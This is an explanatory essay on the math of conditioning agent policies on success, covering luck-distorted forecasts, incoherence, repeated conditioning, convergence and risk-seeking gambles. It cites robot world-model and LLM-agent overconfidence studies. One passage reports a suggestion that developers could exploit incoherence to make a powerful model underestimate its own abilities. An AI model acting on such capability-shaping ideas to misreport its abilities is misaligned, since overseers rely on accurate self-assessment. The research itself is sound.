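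The difference does not make the success-conditioned policy wrong in any state. At the dock with no ferry, the policy still weights each action by its true success rate from there. But the difference matters when a program has to learn the policy from examples. Only 40 of the traveller's 380 successful trips show what to do when there is no ferry, yet the program will find no ferry on more than a quarter of its trips.

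Russo proves that if a model imitates the successful runs imperfectly, its success rate can differ from that of the exact policy by at most √(M × error / 2), where the error is the model's excess loss at predicting the actions in those runs. To find M, divide how often the new policy visits each state by how often the successful runs visit it, and take the largest ratio. For the traveller, the largest ratio is at the dock with no ferry, where 27.4% divided by 10.5% gives 2.6. For the same imitation error, the maximum difference in success rate is therefore 1.6 times what it would be if M were 1.

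### When the agent's choices settle everything

If every action has only one possible result, assuming success cannot change the probability of that result. The transition probability is 1 and Q(s,a) equals V(s'), so the chance factor is also 1 and the posterior contains only action factors. Karwowski proves that the trajectories in the posterior then have exactly the same probabilities as those the agent produces when it acts on the success-conditioned policy, so M is 1.

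In such a setting, even the forecast of certain success comes true. Suppose a language model writes a two-letter code, choosing A or B with equal probability for each letter, and only "BA" is correct. It succeeds 25% of the time. Given success, the first letter is always B, and after B the second letter is always A. A model that follows these conditional probabilities exactly will always write the correct code. Plain text generation works the same way on a larger scale. A real model can still fail because it only approximates the posterior, not because it treats chance events as if it controlled them.

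This depends on the finished text alone determining whether it succeeds. If people grade the answers and some are more lenient than others, chance still affects the grade after the text is finished. A mediocre answer that happened to reach a lenient grader is then recorded as a success, and the posterior predicts that the next answer like it will pass. The action weights still count such answers at their true pass rate.

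### Tools, users and simulated worlds

Chance matters again when a language model interacts with anything outside its own text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast two kinds of training. In the older kind, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and stops, and the transition is deterministic. In the newer kind, the model works as an agent over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and receiving their results or messages from users. These results and messages depend on the environment, so each next state is uncertain.

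Suppose such an agent runs a search that finds a useful page 60% of the time. It completes its task 80% of the time when it has the page and 20% of the time when it does not. Overall it succeeds 56% of the time, and 86% of its successful runs contain the useful page. If developers keep only the successful transcripts and train the model to predict everything in them, the model will learn to predict that searches like this one work 86% of the time.

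Developers can avoid teaching this by training the model to predict only the text it wrote itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats this as a strict rule for agents and excludes tool results, retrieved pages and users' messages from the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Without the rule, it warns, a model learns to invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling a tool and reading the answer. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies the rule to coding agents by leaving the environment's responses out of the loss. It also keeps only the attempts whose code passes every test.

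This kind of training fits the action factor and leaves out the chance factor, but it does not change which results appear in the transcripts. The agent in the example would still learn mostly from runs where the search worked, and would see relatively few examples of how to recover when it failed.

A world model predicts what will happen after a given action, so its developers have to model the environment. If they train it only on successful runs and it fits the data perfectly, it learns the success-conditioned transition probabilities. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, includes a model trained mostly on successful handling of objects. When the instruction specified that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, the model produced a video of the robot lifting it cleanly.

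In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency on 484 sequences of robot actions that they had run and seen fail. A released world model gave 79% of them a predicted value above 0.5, although a failure should score zero. On average, it rated the failed sequences almost exactly as highly as successful ones. Conditioning chance events on success is only part of the cause. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that sees just one action in each situation can fit its data without learning what other actions would have done. A model trained on successes therefore lacks evidence about bad actions as well as bad luck.

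*GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates inside world models with those in a simulator, using several versions of a robot's policy. Two of the world models overestimated success throughout, especially for the weaker versions. The chance factor would produce the same pattern, because predicting near-certain success for every policy overestimates most for the policies that fail most often. Such predictions also make good and bad policies look more alike than they are, which is a serious fault when developers use the model to choose between them.

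## What does it assume about the agent's own later actions?

An agent that weighs its next action by assuming success calculates as if all its later actions will follow the starting policy. If it will assume success again at every later step, it will do better than the starting policy, so the calculation undervalues options that need skill later on. The posterior over whole trajectories includes only later actions that worked, so it overestimates how well the agent will do if it returns to the starting policy after the first step.

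The commuter's record shows both errors. She weighted the bus by its success rate of 50%, but if she conditions on success again at the interchange, it will get her to work on time on 54% of mornings. On the other hand, she always walks from the interchange at 8:55 on her successful mornings, although under her old habits she does so only half the time.

### The mountain race

Karwowski and Douglas use a race with two choices to show how assuming success can undervalue skill. A runner first picks a trail, either over a ridge or through a forest, and each trail later forks. On the ridge, one turn leads quickly to the finish and always succeeds, while the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both turns lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The runner's starting policy is to choose at random both times.

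Under that policy, the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest three quarters of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.625. Assuming success gives these weights for the first choice:

P(ridge | success) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.4

P(forest | success) = 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6

The runner therefore becomes more likely to take the forest. But a runner who reaches the ridge and conditions on success again will always take the good turn, because nobody who fell into the chasm succeeded. This runner is certain to succeed on the ridge, and the weight of 0.4 reflects a mistake the runner would never make.

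| First choice | Choice at the fork | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.625 |
| Conditioned | Random | 0.65 |
| Random | Conditioned | 0.875 |
| Conditioned | Conditioned | 0.85 |
| Always the ridge | Always the good turn | 1 |

Conditioning both choices on success is much better than choosing at random, but all of the gain comes from the choice at the fork. A runner who conditions only that choice succeeds 87.5% of the time, and conditioning the first choice as well lowers this to 85%.

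The posterior contains the information needed for the first choice, since every successful run over the ridge took the good turn. But the weight on the ridge depends on how many successful runs began there, and half of the ridge runs ended in the chasm. The information can also mislead a runner, who might choose the ridge because successful runners always take the good turn there, then turn at random and fall into the chasm half the time.

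Assuming success undervalues an option more when the option requires more good later moves. In a card game devised by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. A player who starts with diamonds and then chooses at random wins a quarter of the time, so assuming success gives diamonds a weight of 1/3 and hearts 2/3 in the first round. Yet a player who starts with diamonds and assumes success in every round always wins. If winning required ten more diamonds after the first, instead of two, the first-round weight on diamonds would be about 0.2%, although that player would still always win.

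### Incoherence

Douglas and colleagues named this problem "predictor-policy incoherence" in 2024. An agent is incoherent if it chooses its current action as if its later actions will follow the starting policy, when they will follow the conditioned one.

They present it as a relative of the auto-suggestive delusion. Here the model treats its own action as evidence about who is acting. Suppose the training data contain a few expert players and many beginners, and both groups sometimes open with the same ambitious move. Most players who make that move are beginners and go on to lose, so a model that conditions on winning tends to avoid it, even if the model would have continued like an expert. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions are already accurate for the players in its data.

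Douglas and colleagues expect such agents to be too cautious about strategies that need several good moves in a row. They also suggest that developers could exploit this to make a powerful model underestimate its ability to carry out complex sequences of actions.

They measure incoherence by conditioning the policy on success once more and adding up how far the action probabilities move in each state, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A drawback is that the total is above zero even for a single choice between two unequal options, where there are no later actions to misjudge.

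Karwowski's 2025 treatment removes this drawback by comparing the policy with one recalculated from its own success rates. It first calculates how often each action would succeed if all later actions followed the original policy. A fixed rule then turns these success rates into action probabilities. The rule can take several forms, but it must never give a more successful action a lower probability than a less successful one. Incoherence is the KL divergence between the original policy's trajectory distribution and the recalculated policy's.

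For the mountain race, a simple rule is to make each probability proportional to the success rate. The runner who conditions both choices succeeds 100% of the time on the ridge and 75% in the forest, so the recalculated probabilities are 4/7 and 3/7 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.059. A runner who used 4/7 and 3/7 would be coherent under this rule and would succeed 89% of the time.

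Karwowski constructs coherent policies by repeating the recalculation. The first pass settles the last choice, because no other choice comes after it, and each further pass settles the one before. Shachter and Peot had already handled a series of decisions in this order, from last to first.

A coherent policy can still be a bad one. Suppose a runner always takes the forest, but would turn into the chasm if he were on the ridge. He correctly expects to fail on the ridge, so he is right to avoid it. Under a rule that always takes the most successful action, his incoherence is zero, and he keeps winning 75% of the time even though he could win every time.

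Karwowski also measured incoherence in 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. Conditioned policies tended to be more incoherent in problems where the actions that work best for a random agent differ from those that work best for an optimal one, with a moderate correlation of about 0.40. Karwowski connects this with work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, tends to fail in such problems.

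### Calling a hidden coin

Taking later actions from successful trajectories is most misleading when success depends on something the agent cannot see. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or a game, which succeeds if the agent correctly calls a fair coin toss it cannot see. Under the starting policy, the agent picks the game half the time and calls heads or tails at random.

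The agent wins half of its games however it calls. In every game it wins, the call matches the coin, with both heads in half of these games and both tails in the other half. The coin therefore still looks fair in the posterior, and the agent still calls heads half the time. The forecast is wrong only in that the calls always match a coin the agent never saw, so comparing the forecast odds of heads with the true odds would not reveal the problem.

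An agent that expects its calls to match the coin will value the game at 1 and choose it over the safe option. In effect, it has picked the best call for each side of the coin and averaged the results, but it could make the best call every time only if it saw the coin first.

The weight on the agent's first action avoids this mistake. It uses success rates of 0.5 for the game and 0.6 for the safe option, which gives the game a probability of 45%. Ranking the safe option higher is correct only because the coin is hidden. If the agent saw the coin before calling, it could win every time, and the game would be the better choice. But because the agent's past calls were random, the weight would still use 0.5 for the game and wrongly favour the safe option.

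| Calls used to value the game | Value of the game | Choice if the coin is hidden | Choice if the agent sees the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as under the starting policy | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| The best call fixed in advance | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| As they appear in successful games | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| The best call given what the agent will know | 0.5 if hidden, 1 if seen | Right | Right |

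A correct valuation lets each later action depend on everything the agent will know by then, and on nothing else. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues make a related point about problems in which the agent observes each state as it arrives. When results are random, none of the standard types of inference they compare calculates the expected reward of the best policy exactly. They show that these types and the type required for planning differ only in how heavily they weight uncertainty about different parts of the future.

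If a player discards the lost games, the remaining record is identical to that of an expert who could see the coin. A model trained to predict everything in the successful games would therefore make the same error as the model in the two-box example from Ortega and colleagues. After calling heads, it would expect the coin to be heads, although no player in its data knew how the coin had landed.

### Conditioning again on fresh runs

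The usual remedy for incoherence is to repeat the procedure. The agent acts on its success-conditioned policy, records what happens, treats that policy as its new starting policy and conditions on success again. It needs fresh runs because the later actions in the old record came from the old policy. Conditioning on the old record again would change nothing, since the first conditioning already removed every failed run. Karwowski notes that the fresh record should include failures as well as successes, so that chance events appear at their true rates.

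In the second round of the mountain race, every runner who takes the ridge also takes the good turn. The ridge's success rate is now 1, and its weight becomes 0.4 × 1 / 0.85, or 0.47. In the third round the weight rises to 0.54, exceeding the original even chance for the first time. It passes 99% in round 19. In the game with the visible coin, the weight recovers sooner, rising from 45% after one round to 58% after two.

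Each round still looks slightly out of date, because it assumes that later actions will follow the previous round's policy. This matters less as successive rounds change the policy less.

When each action has only one possible result, Karwowski proves that k rounds have the same effect as conditioning once on a stricter success event, in which the same trajectory must succeed k times. For the race, two rounds are equivalent to replacing the forest's 3/4 with 9/16, which again gives the ridge a weight of 0.47. Developers can therefore either repeat the training or get a similar effect each time they use the model by generating several attempts and keeping the best. When actions have random results, the equivalence no longer holds exactly. In Karwowski's example, two rounds give one action a probability of 41.0%, and the stricter event gives it 41.2%.

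Repetition raises the success rate, but it does not steadily reduce incoherence. Under the proportional rule, incoherence in the mountain race falls from 0.059 after the first round to 0.002 after the third. It then rises, because the weight on the ridge passes the coherent value of 4/7 and continues towards 1. Karwowski found the same fall and rise in experiments, and proved that incoherence disappears in the long run if the rule also increasingly favours the best action.

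Douglas and colleagues tested repetition on a small transformer that played tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. They trained it on every possible game, conditioned it on winning, and then fine-tuned it twice on its own games. With a draw counting as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When moving second, it improved from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for fine-tuning. Their measure of incoherence for the first player fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. These results support repetition as a way to improve play, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from greater coherence.

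Developers also have to decide how often to collect fresh runs. Russo shows that if they do so after every small training step, repeated conditioning becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in the direction that most increases its success rate. If they take many training steps on the same runs, the model moves towards the policy conditioned on its old behaviour. Collecting fresh runs often takes far more resources than extra training steps, so developers have a reason to let the assumption about later actions go out of date for a while.

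### Does repetition reach the best policy?

Russo left open whether repeated conditioning converges on the best policy, and warned that progress might stall because nothing forces the agent to explore. Douglas and colleagues had already proved convergence for problems with a fixed number of steps, provided that the starting policy gives every action some probability. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had proved it for an older algorithm with the same updates. Their proof applies when the agent can set its action probabilities in each state separately, without a neural network or other approximation.

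Brun and Sun proved a more general result in 2026. They showed that the value of every state converges to the highest value that any policy could achieve using only actions to which the starting policy gives some probability. The theorem covers goals measured by total reward as well as yes-or-no success. It assumes that values are finite and well defined, that every state has some chance of success at the start, and that the agent calculates each update exactly.

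Values never fall from one round to the next and cannot rise above the maximum, so they must converge. Suppose one action's value converged to 10% above the average for its state. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its value divided by that average, so this action's probability would grow by about 10% per round until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. In the limit, then, no supported action can be better than the average for its state. A policy with this property is the best available.

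Brun and Sun also calculated how many rounds are enough to get within ε of the best value. For a single decision, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε), so each halving of the error takes a fixed number of extra rounds. That fixed number is larger when the best two actions are closer in value. For Russo's two arms, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, their bound adds about 35 rounds per halving.

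Brun and Sun's bound is much weaker for discounted problems, in which a reward loses a fixed fraction of its value with each step of delay. The number of rounds is at most proportional to (1/ε)^p, where ε is the permitted error and the exponent p can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and under the starting policy the best action is worth at least 0.5 in every state, on a scale where the maximum is 1. One version of the bound then has an exponent of about 98, so halving the permitted error would multiply the limit on the number of rounds by roughly 2^98. This limit is a poor guide to typical speed, and they acknowledge that convergence may be faster in practice.

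Value iteration and policy iteration, two standard methods for discounted problems with known odds, need only a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε). Brun and Sun argue that the slowness of repeated conditioning has some advantages. It avoids drastic changes of policy, and the agent never completely stops trying any action it started with, so it can keep estimating the value of every action from its own runs.

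Because untried actions stay at probability zero, a runner who never tries the ridge will remain at 75% however often he conditions on success. With a limited number of runs, an agent can also lose an action that began with a nonzero probability. In the version of the card game that takes eleven diamonds to win, 1,000 random games have a 61% chance of containing no winning run of diamonds. A policy that exactly copied the successful games in such a record would never start with diamonds, and further rounds would not change that.

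The theorem also does not extend to every method that repeatedly imitates past successes. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that follow commands to reach a given goal in a given number of steps. These agents label each stretch of past behaviour with the goal it reached, whatever the command was, and learn which actions led there. Brun and Sun's guarantee does not apply to these agents because it concerns one fixed objective.

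Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove that repetition leads these agents to optimal behaviour when every action has only one possible result, and that behaviour stays close to optimal under small amounts of randomness. For unlimited rounds, the second proof needs extra conditions, such as a single optimal policy. In more random environments, they found cases where a tiny change in the transition probabilities caused a sudden jump in how often the agent reached its goals. They don't need the extra conditions for a version that mixes some uniformly random actions into the policy after every round, which also prevents the agent from abandoning any action completely.

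### Luck remains in the forecast

Repeating the process brings the agent's assumptions about its later actions closer to what it will really do, but its forecast of chance events remains distorted. Each new record contains chance events at their true odds, so the distortion does not accumulate over rounds. However, it returns whenever the agent assumes success, because successful runs are still partly selected for luck.

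For the traveller at the bay, the ferry was running on 69% of the successful trips that began at the dock. If he has no choices left to improve once he reaches the dock, this figure will still be 69% after 100 rounds, far above the true 20%, although by then he will almost always take the road.

The forecast eventually becomes accurate in the mountain race, because the best policy there needs no luck, but it can never become accurate in the hidden-coin game. An agent with no safe option would still win only half its games however many rounds it conditioned on success, and every game it won would still contain the right call.

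## Do choices still improve when the beliefs are too hopeful?

Choices still improve if success is a yes-or-no event and the agent conditions on it again in every state it reaches. From every state, the new policy is then at least as likely to succeed as the starting policy, even when actions have random results and the agent's forecast of those results is far too favourable. Russo's 2026 proof of this is the strongest reply to the objection that assuming success is wishful thinking. The false forecast does harm when the agent decides how much to give up for a chance of success or how to prepare for failure.

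### A gain at every state

The success-conditioned policy multiplies the prior probability of each action by Q(s,a)/V(s). Since the advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), the same rule can be written as

P(a | s, success) = prior(a | s) × (1 + advantage(s,a) / V(s))

Q(s,a) averages over the next states at their true odds, so the success-conditioned transition probabilities do not appear in this formula.

Suppose the agent draws one action from the new policy and then returns to its starting policy. Under the starting policy, the average advantage at any state is zero, because V is the average of Q. Under the new policy it is

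expected advantage at s = Σ prior(a | s) × advantage(s,a)² / V(s) = Var(Q) / V(s)

This equals V(s) times Var(Q)/V(s)², the squared coefficient of variation of Q. That ratio, which is never negative, is the state's action-influence, as Russo defined it for a single decision.

The agent does not really return to its starting policy after one step. To add up the gains over a whole task, Russo uses the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. Imagine one agent that follows the new policy for three steps before reverting to the old one, and another that follows it for four. They differ only in how they choose their fourth action, so the difference between their success rates is the expected advantage at the states where the new policy has brought them by then. Adding up these differences, from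 zero steps to the end of the task, leads from the old policy to the new one. *Performance Difference Lemma*, a set of course notes, derives the lemma by the same kind of recursion. For the success-conditioned policy it gives

new success rate − old success rate = Σ visits(s) × V(s) × action-influence(s)

where visits(s) is the average number of times that the new policy really visits state s. No term in the sum can be negative.

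For the commuter, the terms are:

| Situation | V | Action-influence | Expected advantage | Visits under the new policy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Interchange at 8:40 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Interchange at 8:55 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

Together they raise her success rate from 60% to about 64.6%. More than a third of the gain comes from the interchange at 8:55, although she was there at that time on only two of her 60 successful mornings. When she leaves home, she forecasts almost no chance of arriving there so late. Once she is there, she conditions on success from 8:55, and the earlier forecast no longer matters.

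The same sum can start from any state, and its first term shows that the success rate from there rises, as a fraction of the old rate, by at least that state's action-influence. Russo's corollary states that the overall success rate strictly increases, but the proof shows only that it does not fall. The rate rises if the new policy reaches at least one state where the available actions differ in how often they succeed.

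Štrupl and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that choices improve at every state, and they linked the improvement to the variance of Q. Russo added the exact size of the improvement. Brun and Sun extended the guarantee to rewards that the agent collects along the way, although the update is then no longer a conditional probability.

The theorem also limits the harm from incoherence. The runner in the mountain race undervalues the ridge, but conditioning on success can never make the runner do worse than the starting policy.

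An agent that fixes its actions in advance has no such protection. Suppose a guard opens one of two doors at random each morning, and a visitor who can see which one is open walks to it 90% of the time. Her successful mornings are split evenly between left and right. She always gets in if she looks first and then conditions on success, but only 50% of the time if she draws a direction from that record before looking.

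### What the policy change reveals

Russo's identity between relative improvement, chi-squared policy change and action-influence also holds at every state of a longer task, where the improvement is the gain from drawing one action from the new policy. The formula for the new policy shows why. For each action,

new probability / old probability − 1 = advantage(s,a) / V(s)

The chi-squared divergence is the average square of the left side, and action-influence is the average square of the right side.

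To apply the identity to a whole task, Russo adds up the divergence over the states in successful trajectories. The total equals the first-order improvement, which is the relative gain the agent would make if it still visited each state as often as it did under its starting policy. The commuter's first-order improvement is 8.5%, but her actual improvement is 7.7% because she now takes the bus less often and so has fewer chances to choose better at the interchange.

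Developers can estimate the first-order improvement by taking successful transcripts from the old model and comparing the probabilities that the old and new models give to every possible next action. Comparing only the actions in the transcripts would bias the estimate, because those actions come from successful runs.

Russo leaves open how well this works in large-scale training. The identity applies to the exact success-conditioned policy. A badly trained model can also move far from its starting policy, and its divergence would then partly measure its errors.

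### The largest gain within a limit

A first-order estimate becomes less reliable as a new policy leads the agent to different states. Trust-region methods therefore maximize the first-order gain while keeping the new policy close to the old one. In TRPO and PPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind, the user chooses how far the policy may move.

Russo's result for a single decision extends to whole tasks. Success conditioning gives the largest first-order gain of any policy within a limited chi-squared divergence of the starting policy. This divergence is summed over the states in successful trajectories and can be no greater than the total action-influence in those states, so the data determine the limit.

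In the proof, the first-order gain is the average over actions of the relative change in probability times the relative advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of a given size produces the largest average when it is proportional to the relative advantage. Success conditioning meets this condition because it makes the relative change equal to the relative advantage.

This argument supports the direction of the change more than its size. Conditioning on success raises the commuter's probability of cycling from 40% to 50%, which gives an expected advantage of 0.025 at home. Raising it to 60% would double that advantage. The proof does not show that the limit set by the data is the best one, and Russo's example of nearly equal arms shows that an agent may gain very little by staying within it.

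A limit on the chi-squared divergence restricts increases in rare actions much more than the same limit on the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 times. A limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence allows the new policy to take it at most about 1% of the time, while the same limit on the KL divergence from the old policy allows about 16%. If the old policy takes the action once in a million times, the maximums are about 0.1% and 10%. Dropping an action uses much less of the limit, so the commuter can stop taking the 8:55 tram altogether.

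### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes the agent uses the exact posterior, but most trained models only approximate it. Suppose a program learns from the commuter's successful mornings. Because it has seen only two examples from 8:55, it adopts one habit for both arrival times. It takes the tram from the interchange 53% of the time and walks 47%, as she did on successful bus mornings overall. When it arrives at 8:55, it succeeds 9.3% of the time, worse than the 10% under her old habits. Its overall success rate is 62.6%, so it keeps only a little over half of the gain.

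This mistake would barely add to the training error, because so few successful mornings include the 8:55 interchange. The exact policy goes there five times as often as it appears in successful mornings, and Russo's bound on the damage from imperfect imitation allows a loss of up to 26 percentage points here. The actual loss is two points, but a loss of 26 would put the program far below the starting policy, so a small training error does not guarantee an improvement.

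The state must contain everything that influenced both the recorded choices and their results, such as the severity of each case in the hospital. Russo notes that if several people with different skills produced the record, the state may also need to include the history so far, because earlier moves help identify who was acting.

The environment must also stay the same. If roadworks cut the bicycle's success rate from 75% to 20%, the commuter will get to work on time on 38% of mornings with her old habits and 37% with the conditioned policy, which chooses the bicycle more often because it used to work well.

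Finally, the success event must be the agent's goal, and its record must contain only experience from pursuing that goal. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that when an agent pools experience from several goals, repeating the procedure can lower its chance of success in every round.

### Paying for a chance of success

Even if all these conditions hold, the agent can lose money by trusting the forecast. Suppose someone offers the traveller at the bay a prize of 100 for reaching the town before evening, and charges 50 to enter. His full posterior contains only successful trips, so he expects to gain 50. With the success-conditioned policy he arrives in time on 41.8% of trips, so he loses 8.2 on average. He would have lost 12 under his starting policy, so his choices on the trip have improved, but he would have done better not to enter.

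The traveller needs only the ratio of the two success rates to choose between the ferry and the road, and conditioning on success uses the correct ratio. But deciding whether to pay a fee requires the success rate itself, which the forecast replaces with 100%. The traveller will therefore pay any fee between 41.8 and 100, and lose money on average.

If success means winning the prize, an agent that assumes success will always enter, even when it can decline, because declining never leads to the prize. Russo's method of labelling results does better because it counts the fee in the results. The possible results are −50, 0 and 50, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the starting policy, entering scores 0.38 on average and declining scores 0.5. With an even prior, the posterior probability of declining is therefore 57%.

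Whether to buy insurance also depends on how often the agent fails. The traveller must pay 60 for a hotel if he arrives too late, and he can buy cover in advance for 20. He will need the hotel on 58.2% of trips, at an average cost of 34.9 per trip, so the cover would save him 14.9 on average. But his forecast contains no failed trips, so he sees no reason to buy it.

An agent that uses the forecast to plan its reserves will also keep too little. Suppose an expedition has ten stages, and each has a 10% chance of going badly and using an extra day's food. With two spare days of food, the expedition arrives 93% of the time. The posterior includes only trips that arrived, all of which had at most two bad stages, so a third spare day looks useless, although it would raise the success rate to almost 99%. But if the leader treats the amount of food as an action and has packed two or three spare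 days equally often, conditioning on arrival correctly gives three days the higher probability, 51.5% against 48.5%.

### Deciding whether to start at all

Trained systems can also act well while predicting badly. Xu and colleagues worked with a robot model that chooses actions and predicts their results. They trained it further on action sequences they had tested, both failures and successes, and compared it with a model given the same amount of extra training on the original data. On one set of simulated tasks, the comparison model rated 80% of failed sequences above 0.5, while the model trained on tested sequences rated 30% of them that high. Although it predicted failure better, it did not act better, with a success rate of 94.8% against 96.4% for the comparison model.

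Those forecasts matter when someone uses them to decide whether to try an action. In two tests on a physical robot arm, a video model whose extra training used only successful demonstrations predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. A model whose extra training included tested failures did so for 10 of 30.

Language-model agents face the same decision when they get a task they may be unable to finish. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks and asked other copies of the same models to estimate the chance of success. Before any work began, the copies of Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 99% chance on average, but that model solved only 22% of the tasks. If each task cost 50 to enter and paid 100 for success, an agent relying on that estimate would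 expect to gain 49 per task but would lose 28 on average.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such decisions. They offered language models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn $0.50 per contract offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts.

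Neither study traces this overconfidence to training on successes, and it may have other causes. But the contract experiment shows that an agent can make better decisions without an accurate forecast. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It still overestimated its chance of success and became no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 also saw its results but hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its average profit stayed close to zero.

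## When does assuming success lead to bad gambles?

Assuming success leads to bad gambles when the success event gives very good results more weight than they are worth. The agent then favours actions that occasionally turn out very well, even if they turn out badly on average. This can happen when an agent exponentiates its rewards, conditions on a particular high return, or searches for the best trajectory it can predict. These methods can work well when each action has only one possible result, but they can go wrong when chance affects the score.

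The improvement theorem does not prevent bad gambles, because it concerns only the probability of the success event. When results come in degrees, someone has to choose the probability g(x) that a result worth x counts as a success. Conditioning on success then multiplies an action's prior probability by the average of g(x) over its possible results. If g is a rising straight line, as in Cooper's rescaling and Russo's labels, this average ranks actions in the same order as their average results. If g curves upwards, an action can also gain weight just by having more variable results.

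### Turning rewards into probabilities

Levine's optimality variables use a g that curves steeply upwards. At a step with reward r, the variable gives a yes with probability exp(r). This is a valid probability only if r is zero or negative, so a user with positive rewards first subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward. A reward of 0 then guarantees a yes, a reward of −1 gives one 37% of the time, and a reward of −10 gives one about once in 22,000 times. Success means a yes at every step, so a trajectory's probability of success is the exponential of its return.

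Write β(s,a) for the probability of a yes at this step and every later one, after action a in state s. Write β(s') for the average of β over the actions available in the next state s', weighted by their priors. Then

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) × Σ P(s' | s,a) × β(s')

Levine takes logarithms, defining Q(s,a) as log β(s,a) and V(s) as log β(s). In the formulas built from rewards, Q and V are therefore logarithms of success probabilities, measured on the same scale as the rewards. The equation becomes

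Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

where E is the average over next states at their true odds. Researchers call such a formula a backup, because it carries values back from later states to earlier ones. Levine contrasts it with a backup that simply averages the values of the next states:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

The two backups agree when an action has only one possible next state. When the possible next states differ in value, the first backup always gives a higher value than the second.

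Suppose an agent can choose a sure reward of −1 or a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. It starts with an even prior.

| | Sure reward | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −1 | −5 |
| Probability of success | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Value under the first backup | −1 | −0.69 |
| Posterior probability | 42% | 58% |

The agent prefers the gamble, although its average reward is much worse. Under the second backup, the gamble would be worth −5 and the agent would take it less than 2% of the time.

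The improvement theorem still holds here. Conditioning raises the agent's probability of success from 43.4% to 44.4%, but it lowers the average reward from −3 to −3.3. Under Russo's labels, the sure reward would count as a success 90% of the time and the gamble 50% of the time. The agent would then gamble 36% of the time, and its average reward would rise to −2.4.

The size of the possible loss hardly affects the choice. Because exp(−10) is already close to zero, replacing −10 with −10,000 leaves the gamble's posterior at 58%. Rare disasters affect it even less. If an action gives 0 99% of the time and −10,000 otherwise, its average reward is −100. Under the first backup, its value is log 0.99, or about −0.01, so the agent will choose it over a sure reward of −1 in 73% of cases. Levine warns that such policies can lead to "disastrously bad outcomes".

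The preference for gambling also grows with repetition. Suppose the agent must commit to one of the original two options for ten rounds. The posterior probability of gambling every time is 96%, although gambling loses 50 on average and the alternative loses 10. The agent loses nothing only if the coin lands in its favor ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

### Paying for better odds

The first backup values an action as if the agent could improve the odds of the next state by paying a price. This follows from an identity that *Beyond Expectation* (2026) calls the Donsker–Varadhan representation:

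log E_P[exp V] = max over N of ( E_N[V] − KL(N‖P) )

P is the true distribution over next states, and N is any other distribution over them. E_N[V] is the average value if the next state came from N. The KL divergence between N and P is a penalty that grows as N departs from P.

Let N* be the distribution obtained by multiplying each true probability by exp V and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For any N, the expression in brackets equals log E_P[exp V] − KL(N‖N*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is log E_P[exp V], reached only when N = N*. Since exp V(s') is the probability of success from s', N* is the distribution of transitions conditioned on success.

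For the gamble, N* reduces the chance of the −10 from one half to about 1 in 22,000. This raises the average reward from −5 to almost 0 but incurs a penalty of only 0.69, so the backup values the gamble at −0.69. The penalty for completely removing an outcome with probability p is −log(1 − p), however bad that outcome is. Removing a 1% chance of disaster incurs a penalty of 0.01, whether the disaster's reward is −10 or −10,000. Levine explains the risk-seeking in the same way, saying that an agent with even slight influence over its environment would use it to remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes.

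*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes this kind of calculation as a game between the controller and a second player who affects what happens next. For some values of a risk parameter, the two players cooperate to reduce costs, and an agent that assumes success plans for this cooperative game. For other values, the second player is an adversary, and the controller becomes more cautious as the adversary gets stronger.

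### Turning the temperature up or down

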